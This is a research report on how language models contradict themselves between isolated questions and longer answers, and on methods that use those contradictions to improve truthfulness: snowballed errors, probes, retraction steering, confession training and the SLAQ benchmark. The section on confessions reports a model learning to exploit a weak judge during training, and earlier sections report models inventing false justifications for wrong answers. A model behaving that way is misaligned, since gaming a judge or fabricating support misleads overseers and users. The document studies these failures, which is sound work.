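# Using contradictions between a language model's answers to make it more truthful

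## What it means for a language model to contradict itself across contexts

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. A model can give different answers to the same factual question when only the surrounding text changes. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "When was Einstein born?" correctly but gives a wrong date when it writes an account of Albert Einstein's life.

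Researchers have tried to use such contradictions to make models more truthful. If the direct answer is usually more accurate, a program could ask the same model about each claim in a draft separately, then use the answers to correct the draft or retrain the model, without an encyclopedia or human fact-checker. Whether this works depends on when the direct answer is more accurate, and on whether a model that contradicts itself less often is also right more often.

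An *isolated question* asks the model about one fact in a fresh context that contains none of its earlier text. An *embedded claim* is a factual statement the model makes while writing a longer text. A *cross-context inconsistency* is a conflict between the model's answer to an isolated question and an embedded claim, or between its statements in two other contexts, such as separate conversations.

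### How earlier text shapes later text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) uses the example "Mike Trout plays for the". The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's numbers using that token and the ones before it, so the numbers for "plays" can depend on "Mike" and "Trout" but not on "for". From the final numbers for the last token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The most probable token might be "Angels", the name of a baseball team. The program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation.

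For a prompt x and a reply made of tokens t₁ to tₙ, the probability of the whole reply is a product:

p(t₁, …, tₙ | x) = p(t₁ | x) · p(t₂ | x, t₁) · … · p(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The model conditions each new token on all the tokens it has already written. A wrong year in the second sentence of a biography is therefore part of the input for the third, just like the user's request. The procedure never goes back to replace a token. Because the text people write is mostly consistent, a model that has learned to predict it will tend to continue a mistaken passage in a way that fits the mistake. One result is the *snowballed error*, a false claim that supports an earlier mistake and that the model rejects when given the claim on its own.

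In a fresh context, the model's input does not include the draft. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares p(y | x, ∅) with p(y | x, c), where x is the question, y the answer, c the accumulated text and ∅ an empty context. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after debating another model. But those debates were about moral dilemmas and safety queries on which models often disagree to begin with, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a model would change its answer about a birth date.

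Answers to plain factual questions seem more stable, except when the questions are about the topic of the conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fed Google's Gemma 3 model a scripted conversation about the spiritual power of chakras, in which the model's own lines end with it describing itself as a god. Afterwards, its accuracy on general factual questions was 95.0%, down from 99.0% in an empty context. On questions about chakras, it fell from 77.8% to zero. The script was extreme, but a claim embedded in a biography is always on the topic of the biography, where one would expect earlier text to affect the model's answers most.

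Even in a fresh context, a model's answer depends on the wording of the question and often on a developer's instructions. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that no prompt can get outside the model's context to reveal what it "really" thinks. Programs also usually sample tokens randomly from the model's probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different dates on two runs, and a single mismatch may have nothing to do with context. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues avoided this randomness by always choosing the most probable token.

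Standard training scores each output by itself, as Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, a paper that urges developers to train models for consistency. Training raises the probability of a good answer to each input, but no term in the objective links the answers to different inputs. Agreement between a biography and a direct answer therefore has to emerge as a by-product.

### A working definition of belief

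From here on, a model's *belief* means what its answers or internal states indicate it takes to be true. This working definition does not depend on whether the model has a mind.

The simplest way to measure a model's belief is to ask it a direct question. Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues, in a post about work from the summer of 2023, call the reply a *stated belief* and contrast it with a *revealed belief*, which an observer infers from a choice. For example, if a model has to suggest a snack to someone whose doctor recommends potassium, and it picks a banana over an apple, it reveals a belief that bananas contain more potassium. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test designed to separate honesty from accuracy, sets a stricter standard by requiring an answer to stay the same across related questions. Larger models pass its consistency checks more often.

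A model's answer shows only which option it chose, while its probabilities also show how close the other options came. A researcher can read these probabilities from the model's output distribution or ask the model to state them. *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's models of the time on number sequences with more than one correct continuation. The models were consistent 67% to 82% of the time on average, but they usually still placed significant probability on an alternative answer. A model can therefore seem consistent even when a small change of context would be enough to change its answer.

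Researchers can also look inside a model by training a *probe*, a small classifier that uses the model's activations, the numbers in its layers, to tell true statements from false ones. People usually supply the labels. Levinstein and Herrmann trained such probes on a 2023 model from Meta and got 81% to 83% accuracy on scientific facts. When they negated the statements ("The earth doesn't orbit the sun"), accuracy dropped to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific facts and negated sentences about another subject to the training data raised it to only 53% to 60%. The probes had apparently learned some feature that correlates with truth in simple positive sentences but not in other sentences.

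Another kind of probe needs no labels to train. Contrast-Consistent Search, which Collin Burns and colleagues proposed in 2022, takes a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻ and trains a probe p to make this quantity small:

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The left-hand term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The right-hand term rules out answering 0.5 to everything. Neither term measures truth. In Levinstein and Herrmann's reconstruction, the probes met the conditions almost perfectly but were right only 50% to 57% of the time, mostly because they had learned to detect which sentence contained a negation. Their diagnosis applies well beyond this method, because coherence alone cannot single out truth. "Most people believe this" can satisfy the same coherence conditions as "this is true".

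Probes also have trouble with changes of context, which makes them less reliable for settling contradictions. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a probe on general questions and made sure it still worked when a prompt told the model to give opposite answers. During the chakra conversation, the probe's scores stayed fairly steady on general facts, but they flipped on questions about chakras, with false answers scored as more factual than true ones.

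Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) measure this kind of fragility in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. Their probe sorts statements into true, false and neither. For each statement P that the model believes, they take every other statement x that the model does not reject, probe the sentence "Given x, P", and record how often support for P stays above a threshold. A model might support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly, but if it also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, its belief about Oslo is less stable. Across 12 models, the strength of a belief alone explained a median of 39% to 47% of the variation in this stability score, depending on the subject. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, less stable beliefs moved more on average when a user pushed back than equally strong but more stable ones. A model that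 answers a question confidently in isolation may therefore still write something different in a longer text.

Researchers dispute whether any of this should be called "belief". Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a language model is a "stochastic parrot", which stitches word sequences together without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare model computes only which words are likely to follow which, and so has no notion of true and false. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that tracking the truth may help a model predict text, just as an investor who cares only about profit still needs accurate beliefs about companies. They consider the question largely empirical. Others accept that models carry information about the world but deny that there is a single belief to recover, since the answer changes with the context. Lampinen and colleagues, including Shanahan,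 replayed a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious. The probe's readings swung back and forth with each change of speaker, and they concluded that "role play" describes this better than belief. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, found that some lines of conversation led the models they tested to reverse or suspend even basic commitments, though some newer models held out longer. By contrast, Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, report that the most capable models behave as if one degree of belief lay behind many different answers.

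Their test deserves a closer look, because it turns the objection into something measurable. They gave models 500 cases in each of three settings: patients who might have kidney disease, games of Werewolf (in which players try to identify a hidden enemy) and social science experiments with an unknown result. Each case came with 16 prompts, among them requests for a probability, yes-or-no decisions and bets at stated odds. Smolin and Wilder then fitted one hidden number z per case, between 0 and 1, and assumed that the chance of a "yes" to decision prompt j follows

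logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), where logit(z) = log(z / (1 − z)).

Raising z can push the answer to any one prompt in only one direction. If a model's replies to different prompts were unrelated, no choice of z would predict them. For highly capable models, a z inferred from some of the prompts correctly ranked the replies to the remaining prompts about 80% to 95% of the time, while weaker models did much worse.

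This is good evidence against the strong form of the objection, at least for current frontier models. It does not quite cover the Einstein case, because the 16 prompts varied the question and the framing but never placed the question in the middle of a long text the model had written. When Smolin and Wilder let a model reason for a while and then measured its belief, the belief had shifted meaningfully, and they conclude that it sometimes makes sense to assign beliefs to a single conversation rather than to the model as a whole. A method that corrects drafts with isolated questions can work without settling this philosophical question, as long as the isolated answers are right more often than the claims in the draft, which one can check by counting.

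### Consistency, accuracy and calibration

A model is *consistent* if its answers agree with each other, and *accurate* if they agree with the facts. It is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. A model can have one of these properties without the others. If it dates Einstein's birth to 1880 in every context, it is consistent but always wrong. If it alternates between two dates and reports 50% confidence in each, it contradicts itself but may be well calibrated.

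Consistency and calibration also differ in what it takes to check them. Pres and colleagues express consistency as a function φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂) of two inputs and their outputs, equal to 0 if the outputs are compatible and −1 if they contradict each other. Another model, or the same one, can often compute φ without knowing the right answer, whereas checking calibration requires someone to determine which answers were correct. However, a model that gives only vague replies never contradicts itself and gets a perfect consistency score. Pres and colleagues therefore recommend combining consistency with ordinary training objectives that reward helpful and specific answers.

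Papers also measure consistency in different ways, so their figures need careful reading. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues count a short and a long answer as aligned if both are right or both are wrong. In their example, a model dates the First Punic War (264 to 241 BCE) to "264 to 243 BCE" in one answer and "264 to 241 AD" in the other. The two answers contradict each other but count as aligned because both are wrong. They chose this measure to separate a *knowledge gap*, a fact the model gets wrong in every context tested, from a *retrieval failure*, a fact it gets right in one context and wrong in another. The model has a correct answer to fall back on only in a retrieval failure. In the 16 fairly small models they tested, most of the agreement came from facts the model got wrong both times.

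### What a contradiction proves

Two contradictory statements cannot both be true, so a model that makes both has made at least one error, and anyone can establish this without knowing the facts. Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) built a correction method on this in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*. In one of their examples, ChatGPT wrote that the computer scientist William T. Freeman "was born on August 15, 1955, in the United States". When they gave it the opening of the same description again and asked it to fill in when he was born, it answered 1960. (The second request repeated the earlier text, so this was not an isolated question in the sense used here.) At least one of the dates must be wrong, but the two answers alone don't show which one, or whether both are.

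For an isolated answer and an embedded claim about the same fact there are five possibilities:

| Isolated answer | Embedded claim | Visible contradiction? | Effect of putting the isolated answer into the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No | None |
| Right | Wrong | Yes | Corrects an error |
| Wrong | Right | Yes | Introduces an error |
| Wrong | Wrong, in a different way | Yes | Swaps one error for another |
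| Wrong | Wrong, in the same way | No | None; the error stays hidden |

Trusting the isolated answer helps in only one of the three rows with a visible contradiction, and how often that row occurs has to be measured by experiment. In 63.1% of the contradictions that Mündler and colleagues found in ChatGPT's text, both sentences were false, so even a perfect method for picking the true sentence would have had none to pick. That figure comes from a 2023 model and from pairs of sentences that shared their earlier text, so it may not hold for newer models or for properly isolated questions. It does explain why their method deletes the disputed detail instead of choosing between the two sentences. The corrected sentence reads "William T. Freeman was born in the United States." The resulting text contains fewer false statements but also less information.

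The case in the bottom row of the table is the harder problem because an error that the model repeats in every context produces no contradiction. A search for contradictions cannot find such an error, however many questions it includes.

The argument also assumes that the two statements are incompatible. In another pair, ChatGPT called the PlayStation 4 "the eighth generation of consoles in the PlayStation series" and then the fourth generation of that series. These statements conflict, but the PlayStation 4 does belong to the eighth generation of game consoles in general, so changing three or four words would have made both sentences true. With Bartsch and colleagues' number sequences, two different answers are both correct without any rewording. A program that looks for contradictions has to judge whether two sentences are about the same thing, and it can get that wrong.

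### What "without external data" allows

In this report, a method works without external data if it uses only the text the model produces, the model's judgments of that text, the probabilities it assigns and its activations. Such a method doesn't use web search, reference works or labels from people. "Without external data" describes only the correction or further training under study. The model was already trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and any fact it recovers came from there.

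The restriction is useful in practice because outside sources don't always cover what a model says. Mündler and colleagues could not verify 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions against Wikipedia or text from a web search, so a method that relied on those sources could not have resolved them. Their own system retrieves no text, but it uses an "analyzer" model to detect contradictions, and the analyzer can be a different model from the one that wrote the text. If it is also a stronger model, its judgments can draw on knowledge that the writing model lacks.

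Many methods use labels at one stage but not at another. An ordinary probe needs labelled statements for training and can then score new ones without labels. Contrast-Consistent Search trains without labels, but a probe that satisfies its conditions satisfies them equally well if every output p is replaced by 1 − p, so someone who knows a few right answers has to say which end of the scale means "true". Evaluation always requires right answers. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues compared both the short and the long answers with facts from Wikipedia. Without such a reference, nobody could tell whether a model that had stopped contradicting itself had become more accurate or now gave the same wrong answer consistently.

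## False claims that a model rejects when asked about them separately

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, whether 9677 is prime. GPT-4 answered that it is not, and gave 13 × 745 = 9677 as the reason. In a separate session, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. The number is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685.

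The factorisation is a snowballed error, because GPT-4 made it up to match its earlier statement that 9677 is not prime. Researchers often attribute *hallucinations*, false statements that a model presents as fact, to missing knowledge, but that doesn't explain this one. GPT-4 correctly answered the question about the factor when asked without its earlier reply in the context.

### The snowballing experiment

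To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. They chose questions where a wrong answer would need a specific false claim to support it, so that they could extract that claim and check it.

- **Prime numbers.** Is this number prime? All 500 numbers are primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so a wrong answer needs a false factorisation.
- **US senators.** Did any US senator represent a given state and attend a given college? The set contains only pairs with no such senator, so a wrong answer needs a false claim about a real person.
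- **Flight routes.** Given a list of 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, can a traveller get from one particular city to another? The answer is always no, so a wrong answer needs a flight that isn't on the list.

The researchers put the questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4 and took the most probable token at each step. Every wrong answer came with a justification. They extracted the false claim from the justification and asked the same model about it in a new session, for instance whether 9791 is divisible by 13. For the flight questions, they included the list of flights again in the new session.

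| Questions | ChatGPT: wrong answers | GPT-4: wrong answers | ChatGPT: false claims rejected when asked alone | GPT-4: false claims rejected when asked alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 67.8% | 74.8% | 36.9% | 92.5% |
| US senators | 30.6% | 87.0% | 68.6% | 74.3% |
| Flight routes | 82.0% | 88.4% | 96.6% | 94.3% |
| Average | 60.1% | 83.4% | 67.4% | 87.0% |

(ChatGPT's 68.6% for senators may be slightly too high, because the counts printed beside it, 98 out of 153, come to 64.1%.)

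GPT-4 gave 1,251 wrong answers, and when asked separately about the claim supporting each one, it rejected the claim in 1,086 cases and repeated it in the rest. In one of the cases where it repeated the claim, it had said that Willis Smith, a senator from North Carolina, graduated from Dartmouth College, which he never attended. When asked separately, GPT-4 confirmed this and added that he graduated in 1917, so the second question did not expose the error.

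The error rates are a poor measure of ability. Every question in a set has the same right answer, so a model's score depends heavily on which word it tends to start with. A program that always replied "no" would get every prime number question wrong and every senator and flight question right. GPT-4 may have done worse than ChatGPT because it tended to start with different answers, rather than because it was worse at arithmetic or at reading a list of flights.

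The rejection rates have a similar weakness. The correct answer to the questions about false factors and missing flights was always "no", and Zhang and colleagues did not ask about true factors or real flights for comparison. A model that tended to answer "no" would therefore have looked well informed. ChatGPT did not simply answer "no" every time, since it accepted 63% of its own false factorisations. The senator questions included some true statements, such as that John P. Hale represented New Hampshire, but Zhang and colleagues did not report how often the models accepted them, which makes GPT-4's 87% harder to interpret.

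A bigger gap for anyone who wants to correct drafts with isolated questions is that Zhang and colleagues only checked explanations that came with wrong answers. Their experiment shows how often a model would catch an error of this kind when asked about it separately, but not how often it would reject a true claim from a correct explanation.

### Why the first word matters

Zhang and colleagues attribute these false claims to the model committing to an answer before it has worked it out, then writing the rest to fit that answer.

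ChatGPT began its reply with "Yes" or "No" 98.4% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 95.7% of the time. In most other cases, the model gave its answer within a few words. People often give the answer first too, but they can think before speaking. A language model that starts with "No" has only the computation that produces that one token to get the answer right.

For some questions this may not be enough. These models are transformers, neural networks that pass each token through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2023 that a transformer of limited numerical precision can solve only a restricted class of problems in a single pass, known as TC⁰. Roughly, these are problems that a computer can split into many small parts and solve all at the same time. Tracing a route through a network seems to require a sequence of steps, and under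 standard conjectures in complexity theory it falls outside this class. Zhang and colleagues argue that testing whether a number is prime does too.

This theory fits the experiment only loosely. It applies to inputs above some size, and nobody has shown that 14 cities or a five-digit number is large enough. It also doesn't cover the senator questions, which are hard because they require searching through many people and checking two facts about each. But the explanation doesn't really depend on this theory, because it only requires that the first word is often wrong, for whatever reason.

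A model conditions each token on the ones before it, so once it has written "No", it generates an explanation that is likely to follow "No". If the number is prime, any factorisation it gives as an explanation is false. The model can either write a false factorisation or take back its answer, which Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 do in only a limited number of cases. Asking about the factor separately removes the "No" from the input, so nothing in the text favours the false factor any more.

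Zhang and colleagues could not see the models' probabilities, so they could not tell how likely the right first word had been. Choosing tokens more randomly barely helped. At the highest setting they tried, GPT-4's average error rate fell from 83.4% to 81.7%. This suggests that the right first word usually had a low probability on these questions.

When a model gets an ordinary factual question wrong, it has often still given the right answer a substantial probability. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined 18 models with between 0.8 and 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The prompts asked for short answers, so each model committed to an answer at the first token. In 16% to 47% of the wrong answers from models trained to follow instructions, the model had given the correct answer a probability of at least 0.2 at that point. The share rose with model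 size. Early commitment can therefore lead to errors even when a question needs no long calculation, because the model may produce a wrong answer when the right one was also fairly probable. In more than half of the errors, however, the correct answer fell below the 0.2 threshold, so the probabilities at the first token often contain little trace of it.

### Models that reason before answering

If early commitment is the cause, making a model work through the problem before it answers should help. Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to each question, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 then got every senator question right. On prime numbers, the error rate fell to 0.4% for ChatGPT and 7.4% for GPT-4. On flights, it fell to 27.8% for ChatGPT and 4.2% for GPT-4.

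The remaining errors were mostly of the same kind. In about 95% of the cases where GPT-4 still answered wrongly, it rejected one of its own false claims when asked about it separately. For ChatGPT, the rate on flight questions was 88.5%. Its overall average of 44% means little, because half of the weight rests on two wrong answers about primes. Each step of the reasoning builds on earlier ones, so a false claim in one step can affect the next. In one flight answer, ChatGPT wrote that three flights left city E when there were only two, then based its next step on the flight that did not exist. In a separate session, it recognized that there was no such flight.

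Reasoning reduced GPT-4's snowballed errors from 1,086 to 55 over all 1,500 questions. The 95% is a share of the much smaller number of errors that remained.

Developers have since trained *reasoning models*, which write long working before they answer, even without a special prompt. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in this working. The researchers gave 2,500 problems to two small Alibaba models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and the reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Thinking. A much larger Qwen model judged the final answers. When an answer was wrong, the larger model found the faulty step and classified it as a factual error or a conflict with the context. It then rewrote each factual error as a standalone question, which the small model answered in a fresh context.

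Nearly 70% of the small model's errors were about facts it got right when asked about them alone. The reasoning model had very few knowledge gaps but still made many errors of this type. This is the closest recent counterpart to the 2023 experiment, and it suggests that training a model to reason removes knowledge gaps faster than interference from the model's own text.

The 70% figure depends a lot on the larger model, which had to find the right step and then write a question about it that didn't give away the answer. An isolated question is also often easier than the step it came from, because someone has already worked out what to ask. Like the work by Zhang and colleagues, this study started from wrong answers, so the figure doesn't measure how often the small model would have been wrong about a correct step.

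Larger models show a related effect. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. To illustrate, they describe a physicist who made major contributions but did not formulate special relativity, and the model must choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. The model is given only the names and the description, and cannot search the web. Separate questions ask it to recall the deciding fact about each scientist.

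The table gives the share of all questions that each model got wrong, and the share that it got wrong even though it answered both separate questions correctly. The second share follows from Hu, Tong and colleagues' published rates. "Low" and "high" refer to how much the model reasoned before answering. (For DeepSeek, they compared a version without reasoning to one with it.)

| Model | Wrong, low | Wrong, high | Wrong but knew both facts, low | Wrong but knew both facts, high |
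|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% | 14.5% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% | 20.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 3.2% | 1.9% | 2.5% |

More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a great deal, GPT-5.2 a little and Gemini not at all. Gemini also helped write the questions, so its low error rate may be misleading. In every setting, 36% to 80% of the errors were on questions where the model got both facts right when asked about each one separately. Almost all the errors disappeared when the prompt included profiles of both scientists, so the models could compare the two people when given the facts.

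These are not strictly snowballed errors, because the model only has to pick a name and can pick the wrong one without having made an earlier mistake. Hu, Tong and colleagues suspect that strong associations from the training data keep the model from using the deciding fact. But they found that models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, which contradicts the simplest version of this idea, that models choose the more famous person. Their results do support the more general point that a model that gets a fact right when asked about it separately won't necessarily use it in a larger task, even when it has time to reason.

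Reasoning gives a model more chances to notice a mistake, but also more chances to make and repeat one. *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that in the later stages of reasoning, models tend to attend to earlier false steps, which makes those steps hard to correct. In one case, a model revised steps that had been right. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) describes cases in which a model reflects on a false claim and ends up more committed to it. Errors can build on each other outside explicit reasoning too. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that one fabrication in a long answer makes the next more likely.

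Researchers can also test recovery directly by planting an error. *PHRBench* (2026) adds a short passage to science and programming questions, and compares models' accuracy when the passage is true with their accuracy when it contains one false element. Across 18 models, the false version lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell the most, from 61.6% to 44.7%. Within several model families, larger models corrected the false passage more often but also lost more accuracy to it. Models fairly rarely corrected the error and then reached the right answer. However, the models hadn't written these errors themselves, and a model might treat a statement in a prompt as information it's supposed to accept. GPT-5.2's replies also averaged only about 45 tokens, so this is a weak test of long reasoning.

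Together, the 2026 results leave little doubt that the effect persists in models that reason before answering. Its extent varies widely, from about one in 20 of the scientist questions for GPT-5.2 to a large majority of the remaining errors in a small reasoning model.

### Whether a model takes back a wrong answer

A model that has written something false can still correct it in the next sentence. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) studies when this happens. The paper uses the term *retraction* for cases where a model writes, immediately and without being prompted, that the answer it just gave is wrong, even if it doesn't supply the right one.

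Yang and Jia used two kinds of question that models often get wrong. One asks for a person with a given profession and birthplace, such as a politician born in New York City. The other asks for a child of a given parent, such as a child of Joe Jackson. They sampled answers from each model and then asked it separate questions about them. If a model had answered "Hillary Clinton" to the New York question, they asked it where she was born. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's separate replies contradicted it. They also kept correct answers that the model confirmed when asked separately. They then placed each answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue from there.

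These are the shares of wrong answers that the models took back:

| Model | Profession and birthplace | Child of a given parent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 13.2% | 1.5% |

Each model kept about three quarters or more of these answers, even though it rejected all of them when asked about them separately. Of the answers that the models did retract, between 77% and 99% were wrong.

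A model that gives a false answer but rejects it when asked separately might represent the answer as false even while giving it, or might represent it as true at that moment. To find out which, Yang and Jia trained probes on the activations just after an answer, using three unrelated sets of general-knowledge and science questions, each with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. They treated the probe's score as the model's belief at that moment.

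The probes were poor at separating right from wrong among the models' own answers, but much better at predicting which answers the model would take back. Answers that the model took back tended to have low scores, while wrong answers that it let stand tended to score as true. This supports the second explanation, and the same pattern appeared in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Yang and Jia also tried three measures of ordinary uncertainty, including how often five sampled answers to the same question agreed, and all three predicted retraction about as well as guessing.

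A correlation like this could arise without the belief causing anything, so they also intervened on it with a technique called *steering*. In each layer l, they took the average activations for correct answers, h̄ₗ⁺, and for incorrect answers, h̄ₗ⁻, in the probe's training data. The difference between them is a vector:

vₗ = h̄ₗ⁺ − h̄ₗ⁻

They then changed the model's activations at the last token of a new answer from hₗ to hₗ + αvₗ to push the model towards treating the answer as correct, or to hₗ − αvₗ to push it the other way. α sets the strength of the push. They made no such change at later tokens.

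On the birthplace questions, pushing Llama towards "incorrect" raised its retraction rate for wrong answers from 25.8% to 92.7%, while pushing it towards "correct" lowered the rate to 0.7%. The other two models responded in the same way.

But steering did not make Llama better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Half of the answers in the test set were wrong, and of the answers it took back under negative steering, only 51.6% were wrong. We can calculate from these figures that it also took back about 87% of its correct answers, up from about 3%. The experiment is good evidence that this internal state controls retraction, but it also shows that a model can admit mistakes much more often without becoming more accurate.

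Negative steering works partly by making the model continue past its answer. Without steering, Llama ended its reply right after the name in 74% of the birthplace cases, before it could check the answer. Negative steering cut this to 0.2%, and the model usually went on to mention something like the person's birthplace. Yang and Jia then tried forcing the model to continue without steering, by adding the word "is" after the name. Retraction of wrong answers rose from 25.8% to 57.4%, and 82.5% of the retracted answers were wrong. Adding "is" didn't help on the questions about parents and children. Steering had a further effect even when "is" was added, mainly by changing the information about the answer that reached later tokens.

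The vector seems to represent belief rather than something closer to "a correction comes next", though doubt is reasonable because probes have often turned out to track something else. Yang and Jia calculated it from plain questions and answers that contained no corrections. When they instead calculated a vector from Llama's actual retractions, it worked less well, and more than half of the resulting retractions were odd phrases like "[name]'s teammate". The belief interpretation also fits Lampinen and colleagues' finding that a conversation can flip a probe's readings on the topic under discussion.

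Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, gave better results than steering every answer. Yang and Jia trained each model to follow correct answers with "is the correct answer" and wrong ones with "is not the correct answer". Llama then took back 84.5% of its wrong answers to new birthplace questions, and 78.2% of the answers it took back were wrong. The original probes separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than before, and the original steering vectors still worked. Fine-tuning seems to have changed what the model represents as true just after an answer, as well as teaching it a new phrase.

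This training used reference data to label the answers. However, Yang and Jia had kept only answers where the model's separate replies agreed with those labels, so the model could in principle have labeled these answers itself. It could not correctly label answers about facts that it gets wrong in every context.

They also tried steering only where it seemed necessary, using an additional probe trained on the model's own answers with correct labels. The probe judged each answer, and they steered towards "incorrect" or "correct" accordingly. Llama then took back 74.2% of its wrong answers, and 80.5% of its retractions were justified. These results are close to those of fine-tuning, but the method relies mostly on the extra probe to tell true from false.

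A small test suggests that the effect extends to mathematics. Yang and Jia collected 188 of Llama's wrong solutions to school-level word problems, and GPT-4.1 marked the first wrong token in each. In one problem, a restart interrupts a 200 GB download at 40%, and the download has to begin again. Llama wrote that 60% of the file remained. With negative steering at that point, it wrote that the download had to start over and based the rest of its solution on downloading the whole file. Across all 188 problems, negative steering led to a correct final answer 37.8% of the time. Positive steering also did so 17.6% of the time, so part of the gain probably comes from disturbing the model at the right moment, regardless of the direction of steering.

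Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which often write things like "Wait, no, that's not right" but also recheck answers unnecessarily. The low retraction rates Yang and Jia found therefore apply to models that answer directly, and mostly to small ones.

### Training a model to report on its own answer

Another approach is to leave the answer unchanged and train the model to give a separate account of it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a trial of this with a version of its reasoning model GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message asks for a "confession", in which the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

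During training, one set of scores rates the main answer on qualities such as correctness and helpfulness. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model therefore loses no reward by admitting that it broke an instruction. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes a word count after each sentence, starting with "(12)" after a sentence of 11 words. Its confession reports that it failed to meet the requirement.

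OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour, including hallucination. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all responses. That total includes responses with no violation, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately trained the model with a weak judge that it could fool. The main answers got worse as the model learned to exploit the judge. The confessions were trained with the same judge but became more accurate, apparently because admitting the trick was the easiest way to score well.

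When a model confesses, it still has its earlier answer in context, unlike when it is asked about a claim in isolation. Confessions also mostly report whether the model followed instructions, and factual accuracy is only one part of that. Almost all of the missed confessions occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake. Yang and Jia's probes suggest that many uncorrected factual errors go undetected in this way, since the model represents the wrong answer as true while its own text is still in context. Rewarding honesty encourages a model to report the mistakes it detects, but to detect a snowballed error it may first need to see the claim without the answer that the claim was meant to support.

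## The same fact asked alone and inside a longer answer

The snowballing experiment began with wrong answers, so it could not show how often asking a question on its own would have made a correct text worse. Measuring that requires asking for each fact both alone and inside a longer answer, then marking every answer. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues did this for 3,000 facts with a benchmark called SLAQ (Short-Long Form Alignment for Factual Question Answering).

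### How SLAQ works

The researchers took 600 English Wikipedia articles on subjects from algebra to theology, half of them widely read and half obscure. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote five short questions about each article and one long question asking for the same five facts. The researchers checked all 3,600 questions by hand and found problems in 77.

In the printed example, one of the short questions is "When did the First Punic War occur?" The long question is a request to discuss the Punic Wars by covering five numbered points, and that date is the first. Each question goes to the model in a fresh context, so the short ones are isolated questions. The five statements in the long reply are embedded claims. The long question fixes which facts the reply should include, whereas a model writing a biography chooses them itself.

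Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash marked each answer by comparing it with a reference answer that o3-mini had taken from the article. For fact number k, Sₖ is 1 if the isolated answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and Lₖ does the same for the embedded claim. SLAQ has four scores, each taken over N facts:

F_S = (1/N) · Σ Sₖ, the accuracy of the isolated answers

F_L = (1/N) · Σ Lₖ, the accuracy of the embedded claims

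Align = the share of facts for which Sₖ = Lₖ

Align± = (share of facts right both times) − (share of facts wrong both times)

Alignment alone can mislead, because a model that got every fact wrong would score 100%. Its signed alignment, the last of these scores, would be −1.

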